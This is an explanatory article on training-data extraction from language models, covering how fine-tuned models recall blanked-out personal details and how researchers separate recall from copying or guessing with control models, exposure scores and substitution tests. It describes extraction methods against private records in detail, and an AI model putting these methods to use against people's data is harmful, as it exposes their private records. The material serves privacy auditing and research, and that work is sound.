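# How Language Models Recall Sensitive Training Text That Is Missing from the Query

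## What is recall of text that the query leaves out?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how passages tend to continue, and then writes by continuing the text it is given. Most of what it learns is general, such as spelling, grammar and the usual layout of a letter, but it also stores some text that is specific to a single document, which researchers call memorization. In one form of memorization, recall of text the query leaves out, a person gives the model a document from its training data with a detail missing, such as a name or an account number, and the model supplies the detail because it stored it. This becomes a privacy problem when someone trains a model on private records, because a person who has part of a record may be able to get the rest from the model.

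An invented clinic letter shows how easily other things can pass for recall:

> Dear Dr Hallam,
>
> I saw Tessa Varndell in the asthma clinic on 12 March. Her hospital reference is TV-1203-6841. She is using her inhaler well and I have not changed the dose. I will see her again in six months.

The hospital builds each reference from the patient's initials, the day and month of the visit, and four random digits. Suppose a model was trained on this letter and thousands of others from the same hospital, and someone now asks it for the reference. The meaning of a correct answer depends on what else the query contains.

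- If the query contains the whole letter, the model can read the reference off the page. A model that had never met the letter could do the same. This is copying.
- If the query contains the letter with the reference blanked out, copying is impossible, but the model may still work out part of the answer from cues. A cue is anything left in the query that gives the missing detail away to a reader who never saw the original. The initials and the date are both still there, so a model that has learned the hospital's format can write TV-1203 for a patient it has never come across. Nothing in the letter hints at the last four digits. Guessing gets them right once in 10,000 tries, so a model that produces 6841 straight away has almost certainly recalled it.
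- If the query contains only the name Tessa Varndell, the cues shrink to her initials. The model now has to get from the name to the number without any of the wording that surrounded them in training.

Real records contain many cues that can help a model work out sensitive text. An e-mail address often consists of its owner's name and an employer's domain, so a model can assemble it from a signature. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, inspected the phone numbers that their models had completed correctly and found many cases where the query already held a fax number one or two digits away from the answer. Including guesses, their largest model produced the right e-mail address about 1.1% of the time when given the text that came just before the address in training, and 0.06% of the time when given a prompt built around the owner's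 name.

### How a model stores and produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose each of the last four digits in the clinic reference is one token. A model with no memory of the letter gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so the probability of all four is about 0.0001. From outside the model, memorization appears as a higher probability for the correct digits. If each gets 0.9, the probability of all four is about 0.66.

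The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, the model predicts the tokens in a passage, and the training algorithm compares these predictions with the actual next tokens and shifts every weight slightly to make those tokens more likely. The finished model has no separate store of training documents, so anything that remains of the Varndell letter is in the weights.

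Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes raw pretraining text as plentiful but low in quality, and fine-tuning examples as few but high in quality. A hospital's letters would most likely enter the training data during fine-tuning.

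A fine-tuning example usually has two parts: the input, which is the text the model receives, and the target, which is the text it learns to produce. If the hospital wants a model that turns a doctor's rough notes into letters, the notes are the input and the finished letter is the target. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which for an input x and a target of T tokens is

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

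Only the target's tokens count in the sum. The input influences the predictions, but training does not reward the model for reproducing it. This matters for privacy because the target can contain details that the input lacks. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which the input is a badly written e-mail with a four-digit code redacted, and the target is the polished e-mail with the code restored. Nothing in the input determines the code, so a model can reliably get it right only by storing it.

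Whether a stored detail comes out also depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same query always gets the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated queries can get different answers. A model may still hold a detail that it fails to produce under greedy decoding. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model ranked that number first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers. But the most probable first digit after the opening words was 0, so greedy decoding from those words would have got the first digit wrong. Someone who already knew the first few digits would have been more likely to recover the rest. *The Landscape of Memorization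 in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites a finding by Tiwari and Suh that randomised decoding nearly doubles the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

### Where the concern comes from

Two early studies examined models that are tiny by the standards of 2026. NIST credits *The Secret Sharer* with the first practical demonstration that training data can be extracted from generative language models. Carlini and colleagues planted a canary, an example containing a known secret, in the training data and then looked for the secret in the finished model. To check that real secrets behave the same way, they also trained models on Enron employees' e-mails, which a US regulator had made public, and recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2,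 which OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated text from it in bulk, selected 1,800 suspicious passages and confirmed 604 as training text. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), written for a general audience, explained that many of the personal details appeared in only one document each, though usually several times within it.

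A personal identifier is any detail that identifies a person, alone or together with other details. Names, phone numbers and addresses are the standard examples. Papers mostly use the abbreviation PII, for personally identifiable information. In the clinic letter, the patient's name is an identifier, and so is the reference for anyone who can look it up in the hospital's system. The date, the asthma clinic and Dr Hallam's name might together identify the patient to someone such as a neighbour. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers more than identifiers. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of personal data: "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Tessa Varndell's unchanged inhaler dose falls under that definition, although it would not help anyone to find her.

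### Leaks from the context window

A model that has memorized nothing can still reveal private details from its context window, which is all the text available to it when it answers. Besides the user's question, the context window may hold a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), documents the software has just fetched, and notes saved from earlier conversations. If a hospital assistant has the Varndell letter in its context window and gives her reference number to the wrong person, the harm to her is the same as if the model had recalled it. The fault is different, because the model copied the number from text that somebody had put in its context window. It would have done so even if the letter had been written that morning, long after training ended.

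NIST therefore lists leaks of sensitive training data separately from the theft of prompts and context. Material in the context window can still be hard to protect. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a model's ordinary answers can contain traces of secrets from its context even when it refuses to state them directly.

The word "memory" adds to the confusion, because chatbot companies also use it for a feature that saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. KC and colleagues point out that a person can picture this feature as a place to look up and delete things, and that the weights offer no such place. Removing a saved note, or keeping a letter out of the assistant's reach, stops a context leak but doesn't remove a number stored in the weights. Anyone testing for recall also has to watch for this confusion,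 because a chatbot that can search the web or open files may find the missing detail while answering and copy it instead of recalling it from the weights.

### Why the detail has to be missing

The easiest way to get a model to produce a string is to put it in the query, but the output is then no evidence that the model was trained on the string. In their work on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues called a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They noted in a footnote that every string would qualify under this definition, because a prompt can instruct the model to repeat it. They avoided this problem by prompting only with short openings.

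A fine-tuning experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues shows that this problem matters in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to sort customers' questions to a bank. Among the ordinary examples they mixed 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference code that the model had to repeat in its answer. In one version of the training, the input included the code, and each customer appeared 64 times. After training, the model returned every code correctly as long as the query included it. A tester who saw only this result could easily have concluded that the model had memorized all 64 codes.

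Two further queries show otherwise. When the researchers replaced the code in the query with a different one, the model returned the replacement every time. When they blanked the code out, the model ranked the true code barely better than chance. They measured this with exposure, which scores how highly the model ranks the true secret among all the candidates and here runs from 0 to about 13.3. The median stayed below 1.2, so for at least half of the customers, more than 4,000 of the 10,000 possible codes ranked above the right one. After 64 repetitions, the model had learned to copy the code from the query but almost nothing about which code belonged to which customer.

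The same substitution would work on the clinic letter. If we change 6841 to 2290 in the query, a model that copies will answer 2290, while one that answers from its weights will still answer 6841.

A model can recall a code that the query leaves out. In another version of the bank experiment, the code appeared only in the training target, not in the input, and 16 appearances were enough to bring median exposure to its maximum. For at least half of the customers, the true code ranked first among all 10,000 possible codes, even though the query did not contain it.

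Keeping the rest of the record in the query also gives the model the best chance of recalling the missing detail. Xiong and colleagues report that models reproduce more training text when the query includes more of the text that preceded it. A model that can't produce Tessa Varndell's reference from her name alone could still produce it from the letter with the reference left blank, so failure on the shorter query is weaker evidence that a detail is safe.

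A model can't copy an answer that has been blanked out of the query, but it may still be able to guess it from the remaining cues, which in most real records are less tidy than a pair of initials and a date. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) removed answers from scanned documents and called an answer extractable if the model still produced it from this partial context, whether the model remembered or inferred it. To tell which, they needed a second model that had never trained on the documents.

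## How is recall told apart from guessing?

Pinto and colleagues state their definition of an extractable answer as a formula. Each of their training examples consists of a page I, a question Q and an answer a that is printed on the page. If I⁻ᵃ is the same page with the answer removed, the answer is extractable from a model f when

f(I⁻ᵃ, Q) = a.

The same definition works for text if I is a letter or an e-mail.

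An answer can be extractable without recall because some answers are likely anywhere. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule to split the probability of a continuation s after a text p into two factors:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The first factor, P(s), is how likely the continuation is in general. The second measures how closely the continuation is tied to this particular text. In one example, a model completes a sentence about a murderer with a stock placeholder name. That name is likely in any sentence that calls for a name, so the model could produce it without having stored this one. A large second factor doesn't prove recall either, because the text may contain cues to the continuation. When there are only a few plausible answers, a model will also sometimes pick the right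 one by luck.

### Checking that the answer has gone

The simplest error is to leave the answer on the page. Pinto and colleagues used text-recognition software to find every occurrence of an answer and cover it with a white box, but the software sometimes missed one. An invoice might print its total at the bottom and again on a payment slip, and if the software covers only the first, the model can read the second. The researchers therefore checked about 5,400 answers by hand. They dropped roughly one in seven, either because the removal had failed or because the answer was easy to work out from the page, such as a missing number in a sequence or the total of a visible list. This left 4,654 test examples.

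Partial copies are harder to spot by eye. Luo and colleagues measure them by taking the longest run of characters that the query shares with the removed detail and dividing its length by the length of the detail. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits. If the removed number is 555 0142 and the letter still contains a fax number of 555 0143, the overlap is six digits out of seven, or 0.86.

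### Subtracting what a control model gets right

To separate recall from guessing, Pinto and colleagues trained a control model with the same design on the same data, but with all the test examples removed. They count an answer as memorized if they can extract it from the original model but not from the control. They compare the models answer by answer, rather than subtracting one total from the other. If the original model gets 60 answers right and the control gets 45 right, with 42 in common, then 18 answers count as memorized, although the totals differ by only 15.

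This requires one extra training run, however many examples the tester checks. The control model has to be as capable as the original, because a weaker one would guess correctly less often and make E − G too large. Pinto and colleagues found that leaving out the test examples made no difference to general performance.

The subtraction can miss real recall. If the control model guesses an answer correctly, that answer isn't counted, even if the original model had stored it. The same happens if a copy of the answer is left on the page, since both models can read it.

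The text may also appear elsewhere in the control model's training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines whether a text is in the training data by the runs of n tokens it shares with that data. When n is the length of the whole text, only an exact copy counts, while a smaller n also catches partial copies. Suppose a hospital removes a letter from the control model's training data but leaves in a reply that quotes it. The control model might then recall the patient's reference from the reply, and the subtraction would wrongly count the reference as guessable.

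### Averaging over many training runs

Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data can differ in which answers they get right. With only one control model, some of E − G may be luck. The in/out score deals with this by comparing success rates over many runs:

score = P(correct | example in training) − P(correct | example not in training)

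A score of 1 means that models always succeed if they trained on the example and never succeed otherwise. The idea comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which studied models that assign labels to examples. Feldman says a training algorithm memorizes a label if the model predicts it after training on the example and would be unlikely to predict it otherwise. Feldman and Zhang later looked for ways to test this idea on real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020).

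Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the score to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the dataset. Training a separate model without each document would have taken millions of runs, because each dataset held about two million documents.

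Their score measured how well a model predicted each token of a document from the tokens before it. Pinto and colleagues instead removed the answer from the page before querying the model. If the answer is still there, a model can read it whether or not it trained on that page, and the score stays near zero. To calculate both success rates, they trained 50 models, with each test example in the training data for 25 of them. The results mostly supported subtracting G from E, which takes less compute. Answers in G had low scores, and for most answers in E − G, nearly all the successes came from models that had trained on the example.

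A memorization score of 0 can mean that models always get the answer right or that they never do. Zhang and colleagues therefore also add the two success rates together and call the sum simplicity. It is 2 for an answer that every model gets right and 0 for one that no model gets right.

Duplicates can also lower the score. If the training data holds ten near-identical copies of a letter, removing one changes little, because the model can learn the same detail from the other nine. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* that near-duplicates sharply reduced the score of texts that a small language model could still reproduce almost exactly. The score measures how much the model depends on one copy, so a low value does not show that a detail is safe.

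The main obstacle is the amount of extra training required. To calculate a version of the score for 50 passages by removing one passage at a time, Tiwari and colleagues had to train 50 extra models for each repetition. They propose a substitute that needs no extra training, which divides the probability of the continuation after its own text by its average probability after other texts sampled from the training data. Across the 50 passages, this ratio correlated at 0.71 with the in/out comparison. On the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under the usual test did not count as memorized under the new one.

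The ratio filters out stock phrases well, but it does not remove answers that a model works out from cues. For example, a model might assemble an e-mail address from the signature in a letter. That address is likely after that letter and very unlikely after any other, so it would get a high ratio even though the model recalled nothing.

### Comparing with the base model

When a company fine-tunes a public model on private records, the base model can serve as a control, with no extra training runs. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, company e-mails and reviews of health-care providers. They then discarded every identifier that the base model could already produce. In tests where the model had to fill in a masked name, they discarded every name that the base model also predicted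 correctly.

The filter removes famous names that the base model learned from the web. It also removes some names that are easy to infer from the query, such as a name blanked out of a greeting that also appears in a homepage address in the next sentence. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that the filter undercounts leaks. It excludes a private individual who shares a film star's name, and it excludes a famous person's leaked diagnosis.

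The filter can also count a guess as recall. Lukas and colleagues argue that any leak that survives the filter comes from the private data, but it may not come from the record being tested. Fine-tuning on other patients' letters teaches the model the format of the hospital's references, so it can guess the first part of a reference that the base model gets wrong. A control model fine-tuned only on the other letters would expose this, because it could make the same guess without having seen the record.

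### Substituting a different value

The tester can also change the value in the query, as in the bank experiment. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions with a supporting passage and replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. In one example, the passage reports that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and sorted the new answers into original, substitute and other. Their memorization ratio is

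M = original / (original + substitute).

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 30 times and something else 50 times, M is 0.4. M excludes the 50 other answers, although many may be errors caused by the conflict. In the study, a model trained on one news dataset returned the original answer up to 75% of the time.

Substitution needs no extra training runs, but the result depends on the replacement. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) points out that random replacements can be absurd, such as a song title given as the opponent in a football match. Models returned the original answer more often when the replacements were more sensible, although one might expect the opposite. Random codes avoid part of this problem, since one four-digit code is as plausible as another.

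A low ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the model may never have known the original answer. Testing only questions that the model got right before doesn't rule this out, because the model may have read those answers from the passage. A model that has stored a detail may still copy whatever the query shows, so the tester should run the test with the value blanked out as well as with it replaced.

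Hiding the source and replacing it with a different one can give different results. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained image-reading models on screenshots that showed a code in binary, with the same code in ordinary characters as the target. After each code had appeared 128 times, the models produced none of the codes when the researchers hid the binary version. When the researchers showed the binary version of a different code instead, the models never gave the new code and often gave the one from training. Apparently the models had stored the codes but needed some binary digits in the usual place to produce them, so a test that only hid the source would have missed the stored codes.

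### Measuring how highly the model ranks the secret

All these tests ask whether the model gives the right answer, so they miss a secret that it has partly learned. Exposure, the ranking score from the bank experiment, can detect these weaker traces. Carlini and colleagues defined it for a canary whose secret the tester draws at random from N candidates. If the finished model puts the true secret at rank r,

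exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

The formula comes from counting guesses. Finding the secret without the model would take about N/2 guesses on average, while trying the candidates in the model's order takes r. The model therefore reduces the number of guesses by a factor of N/(2r), whose base-2 logarithm is log₂ N − log₂ r − 1. Carlini and colleagues dropped the −1 for convenience, so an exposure of 1 means the model doesn't reduce the number of guesses, and each further bit halves the rank.

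For a four-digit code, N is 10,000:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits | Chance of ranking this high without recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | certain |

The last column holds only because the secret is random. With real names, a common surname will outrank a rare one even in a model that has seen neither person's record, so the tester has to compare the rank with that from a control model. For random codes, chance alone should give a median of about 1. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bank questions without planting any codes, the median was 0.98.

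Measuring exposure requires no control model, but the tester has to plant the secrets before training and then score many candidates. When there are too many candidates to score, researchers use a sample. In their image tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues used codes from a space of about 8.8 trillion and compared each true code with 19,999 others. The highest exposure they could measure was therefore 14.29 bits, and a code that ranked first in the sample might not have ranked first among all possible codes.

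As with the nine-digit number that Carlini and colleagues planted, a model may rank a secret first and still not produce it. Suppose a model gives the code 6841 a probability of 0.02 and every other code less. Exposure is at its maximum, yet random sampling would produce 6841 only about once in 50 tries. Greedy decoding would never produce it if codes beginning with 1 had a combined probability of 0.20 and those beginning with 6 had 0.12, because the first digit would be 1. The model might also answer with something outside the candidate set, such as a statement that the reference is missing. In the image tests, one large model ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 cases after 16 appearances, but generated it in only 73.

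### A worked test

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its letters, including Tessa Varndell's. A tester blanks out one detail of her letter at a time and asks for it, and the model gets all four of these right:

- the last four digits of her reference, 6841
- the clinic, asthma
- the family doctor's name, Hallam
- the time until her next visit, six months

The tester trains one control model without this letter, then another 40 models, half with the letter and half without. The tester also queries the base model, and finally puts a false value in place of each detail. The invented results are:

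| Detail | Control model | Correct with letter, without letter | In/out score | Base model | Answer after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6841 | wrong | 17 of 20, 0 of 20 | 0.85 | wrong | original |
| asthma | right | 20 of 20, 19 of 20 | 0.05 | right | substitute |
| Hallam | right | 19 of 20, 18 of 20 | 0.05 | wrong | original |
| six months | wrong | 9 of 20, 8 of 20 | 0.05 | wrong | substitute |

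Every control suggests that the model recalled the four digits. If it also ranks 6841 first among the 10,000 candidates, that number's exposure is 13.29 bits. The model guessed the clinic from a cue in the letter, which mentions an inhaler.

E − G contains the digits and the six months. The six months is there by chance, because one control model missed it. Six months is a common interval, and in the 40 runs models named it a little under half the time, whether or not they had trained on the letter.

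Hallam's name looks like a guess in the control model and in the 40 runs, but the base model doesn't produce it, and the fine-tuned model gives it even when the query names another doctor. The results conflict because the hospital wrote to Dr Hallam about Tessa Varndell in earlier years, and those letters stayed in every training set. The model did store who her doctor is, but not from this letter alone. To detect that with a control model, the tester would have to remove all the letters about her and train again.

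If the tester asks for another patient's four digits and the model answers wrongly, those digits don't count as extractable with this query. But their exposure is still 11.7 bits if the model ranks them third among the 10,000 candidates. A rank of third or better would occur by chance only 3 times in 10,000, and someone allowed three guesses could find the digits by guessing in the model's order.

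## What happens when the answer is removed from a question's source document?

The clinic letters are invented, but Pinto and colleagues ran this kind of test on real scanned pages. They used DocVQA, a public collection of industry documents that includes letters, reports, tickets and advertisements. Each page comes with questions whose answers appear on the page. A model only has to find and read out the answer, so covering it removes the only text the model should need. Questions that require reasoning or outside knowledge would be harder to use, because no single part of the page would contain the answer.

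Pinto and colleagues tested three image-reading models, all old and small by the standards of 2026. Donut has 176 million weights and was pretrained on synthetic documents. Pix2Struct comes in two sizes, with 282 million and 1.3 billion weights, and was pretrained on web pages. PaLI-3 has 5 billion weights and was pretrained much more broadly, on images and text in many languages from across the web. The researchers fine-tuned each model on DocVQA's training set of about 40,000 examples. They used the loss on separate validation pages to decide when to stop, a standard guard against overtraining, so the models memorized under fairly ordinary conditions.

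### What the document models recalled

At its highest training resolution, Donut produced 63 of the 4,654 covered answers that its control model could not, or about 1.4%. When the researchers trained it on smaller versions of the pages, the count rose to 109, then 168, then 756 (16%) at the lowest resolution. When a model can't read small print, storing the answer becomes the main way to reduce the training loss. The figure of 63 best reflects normal practice, because the highest resolution also gives the most accurate model. But training at that resolution took 64 high-end processors a full day, so a company with less computing power might choose a lower one.

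The recalled answers included people's names, travel destinations, and serial numbers of tickets and products. Some of these personal details occurred only once in the training set, though a model is usually trained on such an example several times because fine-tuning normally repeats the data. Both Donut and Pix2Struct produced personal details that occurred only once, even at their highest resolutions.

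PaLI-3 recalled the fewest answers of the three models, and at high resolution its control model could also produce most of the answers it got right. Some of those answers were trivial, such as page numbers. Others needed general knowledge that PaLI-3 could have learned in pretraining, such as the meaning of an ambiguous acronym or the properties of a chemical. PaLI-3 was also the best at reading new pages. It scored 87.6 on a scale that gives partial credit for near-misses in spelling, compared with 76.6 for the best Pix2Struct model and 67.5 for the best Donut model.

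Pinto and colleagues suggest that a better-pretrained model may rely less on memorization. That is plausible, but the three models differ in size, design and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference. The subtraction may also understate how much PaLI-3 memorized, because it leaves out any stored answer that the control model can guess. This matters less for personal details. No control model could guess a ticket's serial number, so the subtraction would not have removed any that PaLI-3 had recalled.

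Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering*, ran a similar test on invoices. Their model received an image of each page and its machine-readable text. They removed the supplier's name, and every clue to it that they could find, from both. The model still named the supplier correctly on 3.55% of invoices from suppliers in its training data, against 0.17% for other suppliers. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9, the figures were 4.66% and zero. The two groups of invoices seem to have been about equally hard, since before the invoice training, with nothing removed, the model answered 37.6% of questions correctly in one group and 37.8% in the other.

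Supplier names recur in the dataset, which has nearly six documents per supplier on average, and invoices from the same supplier often share a layout. Pinto and colleagues therefore class this result as generalization, because the model can learn the name from other invoices and apply it to one it has never seen. The name still has to be in the weights, so this is recall in the sense used here, but of a fact that many documents share. Dr Hallam's name in the worked test was the same kind of case.

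### How much of the page and the question the model needs

So far, the tester has had the exact question from training and the right page with the answer removed. Pinto and colleagues then took parts of this away. The table shows how many answers the original model produced that the control model did not.

| What the query contained | Donut | Pix2Struct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question, page with only the answer covered | 63 | about 94 |
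| Exact question, page with all text removed | 26 | 27 |
| Exact question, wrong page | 4 | 21 |
| Exact question, plain image of a single shade | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated question, right page | 0 | 0 |

Removing all the text leaves the layout, logos and pictures, which is roughly what someone with a blank copy of a form would have. The models still produced more than a quarter of the recalled answers, but most of the personal details among them had appeared more than six times in training. The models usually needed some of the surrounding text to produce a detail that had appeared only once.

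The researchers also had another language model reword each question. For example, "What is the address shown in the document?" became a request for the street name and city. Rewording sharply reduced the number of recalled answers, although Donut and Pix2Struct still produced several one-off names, serial numbers and travel destinations. Part of the drop may have occurred because the rewording changed the meaning of some questions. If the original answer also included a postcode, a model that gave only the street and city would fail the test.

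Models still recalled more answers when the researchers changed the image than when they reworded the question. The researchers made pages brighter or darker, rotated them by 5 or 10 degrees, and shifted them by 20 or 100 pixels. Changes in brightness had the least effect. Rotating or shifting the page had more, which suggests that the position of things on the page helps models recall the answer. Pinto and colleagues conclude that knowing the exact question is more useful to someone trying to extract an answer than having an exact copy of the scan.

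A question can occasionally trigger recall of its answer even when the model sees the wrong page. When the researchers paired questions with unrelated pages, Donut still gave 4 of the original answers and Pix2Struct gave 21. These answers included area codes, people's names and document dates, and the sensitive ones had appeared at most twice in training. PaLI-3 gave two answers, neither of which was personal.

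But the question alone is rarely enough. Donut's count falls from 26 with the right layout to 4 with the wrong page, so the page helps even when it has no words on it. The two rows of zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Pinto and colleagues suspect that plain images failed because they are too unlike anything in the training data. The last row shows only that models don't give the answer when asked a different question. Even if a model has stored a ticket's serial number and strongly associates it with the page, there is no reason to expect that number in response to a question about something else.

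The answers counted as recalled with one query also aren't necessarily a subset of those counted with another, because the control model gets the same reduced query as the original. Suppose both models can work out an answer from the surrounding text. If only the original model can still produce it after that text is removed, the answer now counts as recalled.

A stranger would not normally know the exact wording of a training question, but it may not be hard to approximate. Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *DocMIA* that the type of document suggests what the questions were. Tito and colleagues, for example, built their questions from a set of templates for each field on an invoice. If a hospital trains a model to answer questions about its letters, "What is the hospital reference?" is an obvious first guess.

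### Replacing the answer in a text passage

In text question answering, the best-known experiments put a false answer where the true one was. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a language model from Google, to answer general-knowledge questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, each with a passage that a search program had found. In one substitution test, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the memorization ratio is

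M = 17 / (17 + 47) = 0.27.

Longpre and colleagues sampled 40 of the other answers, which the ratio excludes, and found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. A few were the original answer in another form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and slightly more were variants of the substitute. Some of the edited passages were also awkward. Human readers picked out the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages, compared with 91% of the unedited ones.

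During training, the search program often returned a passage that didn't contain the answer. The less often it succeeded, the more the finished model relied on stored answers, and the effect was large. Training on passages that always contained the answer reduced the ratio. In the bank experiment, the model likewise stored the codes when they were missing from the input and copied them when they were there.

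On questions from the training set, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues varied the size within one family of models, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one for PaLI-3, which was the largest of the document models but recalled least. PaLI-3 also had better pretraining than its rivals and could read the pages more accurately.

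The 2022 follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, argues that using a single passage is unrealistic, because most question-answering systems of the time read many at once. Its main model could read up to 100 passages, and the researchers replaced the answer in all of them. The ratio on Natural Questions fell from 14.1% when the model was trained and tested with one passage to 3.6% with 100. On a second dataset, TriviaQA, it fell from 34.8% to 8.5%.

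The extra passages seem to matter more during training than during the test. A model that trained with 100 passages but received only one during the test had a ratio of 1.5%. The search program's results contained the answer for 89% of questions when it returned 100 passages and about half when it returned one. Training on 100 passages therefore rewarded copying far more consistently.

The follow-up also includes an unplanned test that is close to removing the answer. For 11% of questions in Natural Questions, none of the 100 passages contained the answer. In 17.1% of these cases the model wrote an answer that appeared in none of the passages, and 21.3% of those answers were correct. The model therefore answered about 3.6% of these questions correctly. There was no control model, so this figure mixes recalled answers with good guesses.

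### When test answers also appear in training

These results don't show where the stored answers came from. Patrick Lewis and colleagues had earlier found that many questions and answers in the Natural Questions development set, which researchers use for testing, resemble ones in the training set. Longpre and colleagues therefore split the development questions by whether their answer was also the answer to a training question. The ratio was 27.1% for questions whose answer was shared with a training question and 1.5% for the rest.

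The follow-up found a smaller gap in the same direction, even with 100 passages:

| Dataset | Ratio when the answer appears in training | Ratio when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| TriviaQA | 9.4% | 2.8% |

About 86% of the questions tested in both datasets had an answer that also appeared in training, so the averages mostly reflect those questions. The researchers infer that nearly all the stored answers came from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

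That inference is reasonable, but overlap means only that the same answer appeared in the training data, perhaps with a different question. If "Germany" is the answer to 50 training questions, a model may favour it whenever a question asks for a country. It would then return "Germany" instead of the substitute without having stored anything about this question. To show that a model recalls the answer from one example, the tester would need a control model trained on everything except that example.

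### Why a replaced answer and a removed answer test different things

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its letters, and a tester checks in two ways whether the model recalls the random reference numbers of 100 patients. When the tester blanks out the number in each letter, the model gives the correct number for 30 patients. When the tester replaces it with a false number, the model gives the false number for 95 patients and the true one for 5. The memorization ratio is only 5 / (5 + 95) = 0.05, even though the model has stored the numbers of at least 30 patients.

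When the query contains a false answer, the ratio measures how often the model gives the stored detail instead of the false answer it can read. A ratio of 3.6% with 100 passages therefore doesn't mean that the model had stored only 3.6% of the answers. When the answer is blank, the model has no false answer to copy, so the test measures whether it gives the stored detail at all. Someone trying to find out a patient's reference would leave the space blank instead of filling it with a wrong number, so the removed-answer test matches the privacy risk more closely.

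Replacing the answer is still useful for testing whether a system will follow a document that has changed since training, which was the main concern of Longpre and colleagues. It can also reveal a stored detail that a blank does not, as it did with the screenshots of binary codes. But neither method rules out guessing. If a passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, a system could still guess "Germany" from the date.

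The strength of the competition also varies from one subject to another, which a single ratio hides. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* measures it separately for each person, place or other entity. For a question q about an entity, the susceptibility score is

χ = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q),

where A is the model's answer, C is a piece of text placed before the question, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the added text hardly changes the model's uncertainty about its answer, the score is close to zero. In one of the models tested, entities that appeared often in the training data tended to have lower scores. Most substitution experiments use well-known people and places. A model may give up a stored detail about an obscure patient more readily when the query contains a false one, and that again would make the ratio look safer than it is.

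### Tests on current models

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) updated the replacement test. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced every name, date and number with an invented one, keeping the text consistent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers also have to add up. They wrote 12 questions and made 10 invented versions for each article, then tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

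All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, and scores on one type of question fell by up to 15.7 percentage points. But when a model answered a question about an invented version incorrectly, it rarely gave the answer from the real article. Some models also lost points on questions whose answer was the same in both versions, where a recalled answer would have been correct. Familiar names seem to help models reason in some way other than by triggering recall of stored answers.

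This doesn't show that current models have stopped storing answers. Longpre and colleagues changed only the answer, so the rest of the passage still pointed to the original fact. An article about an invented space programme, with invented astronauts and dates, contains far fewer cues that could make a model recall Apollo. The articles are also about famous subjects, and the experiment includes no examples that the researchers added to the training data.

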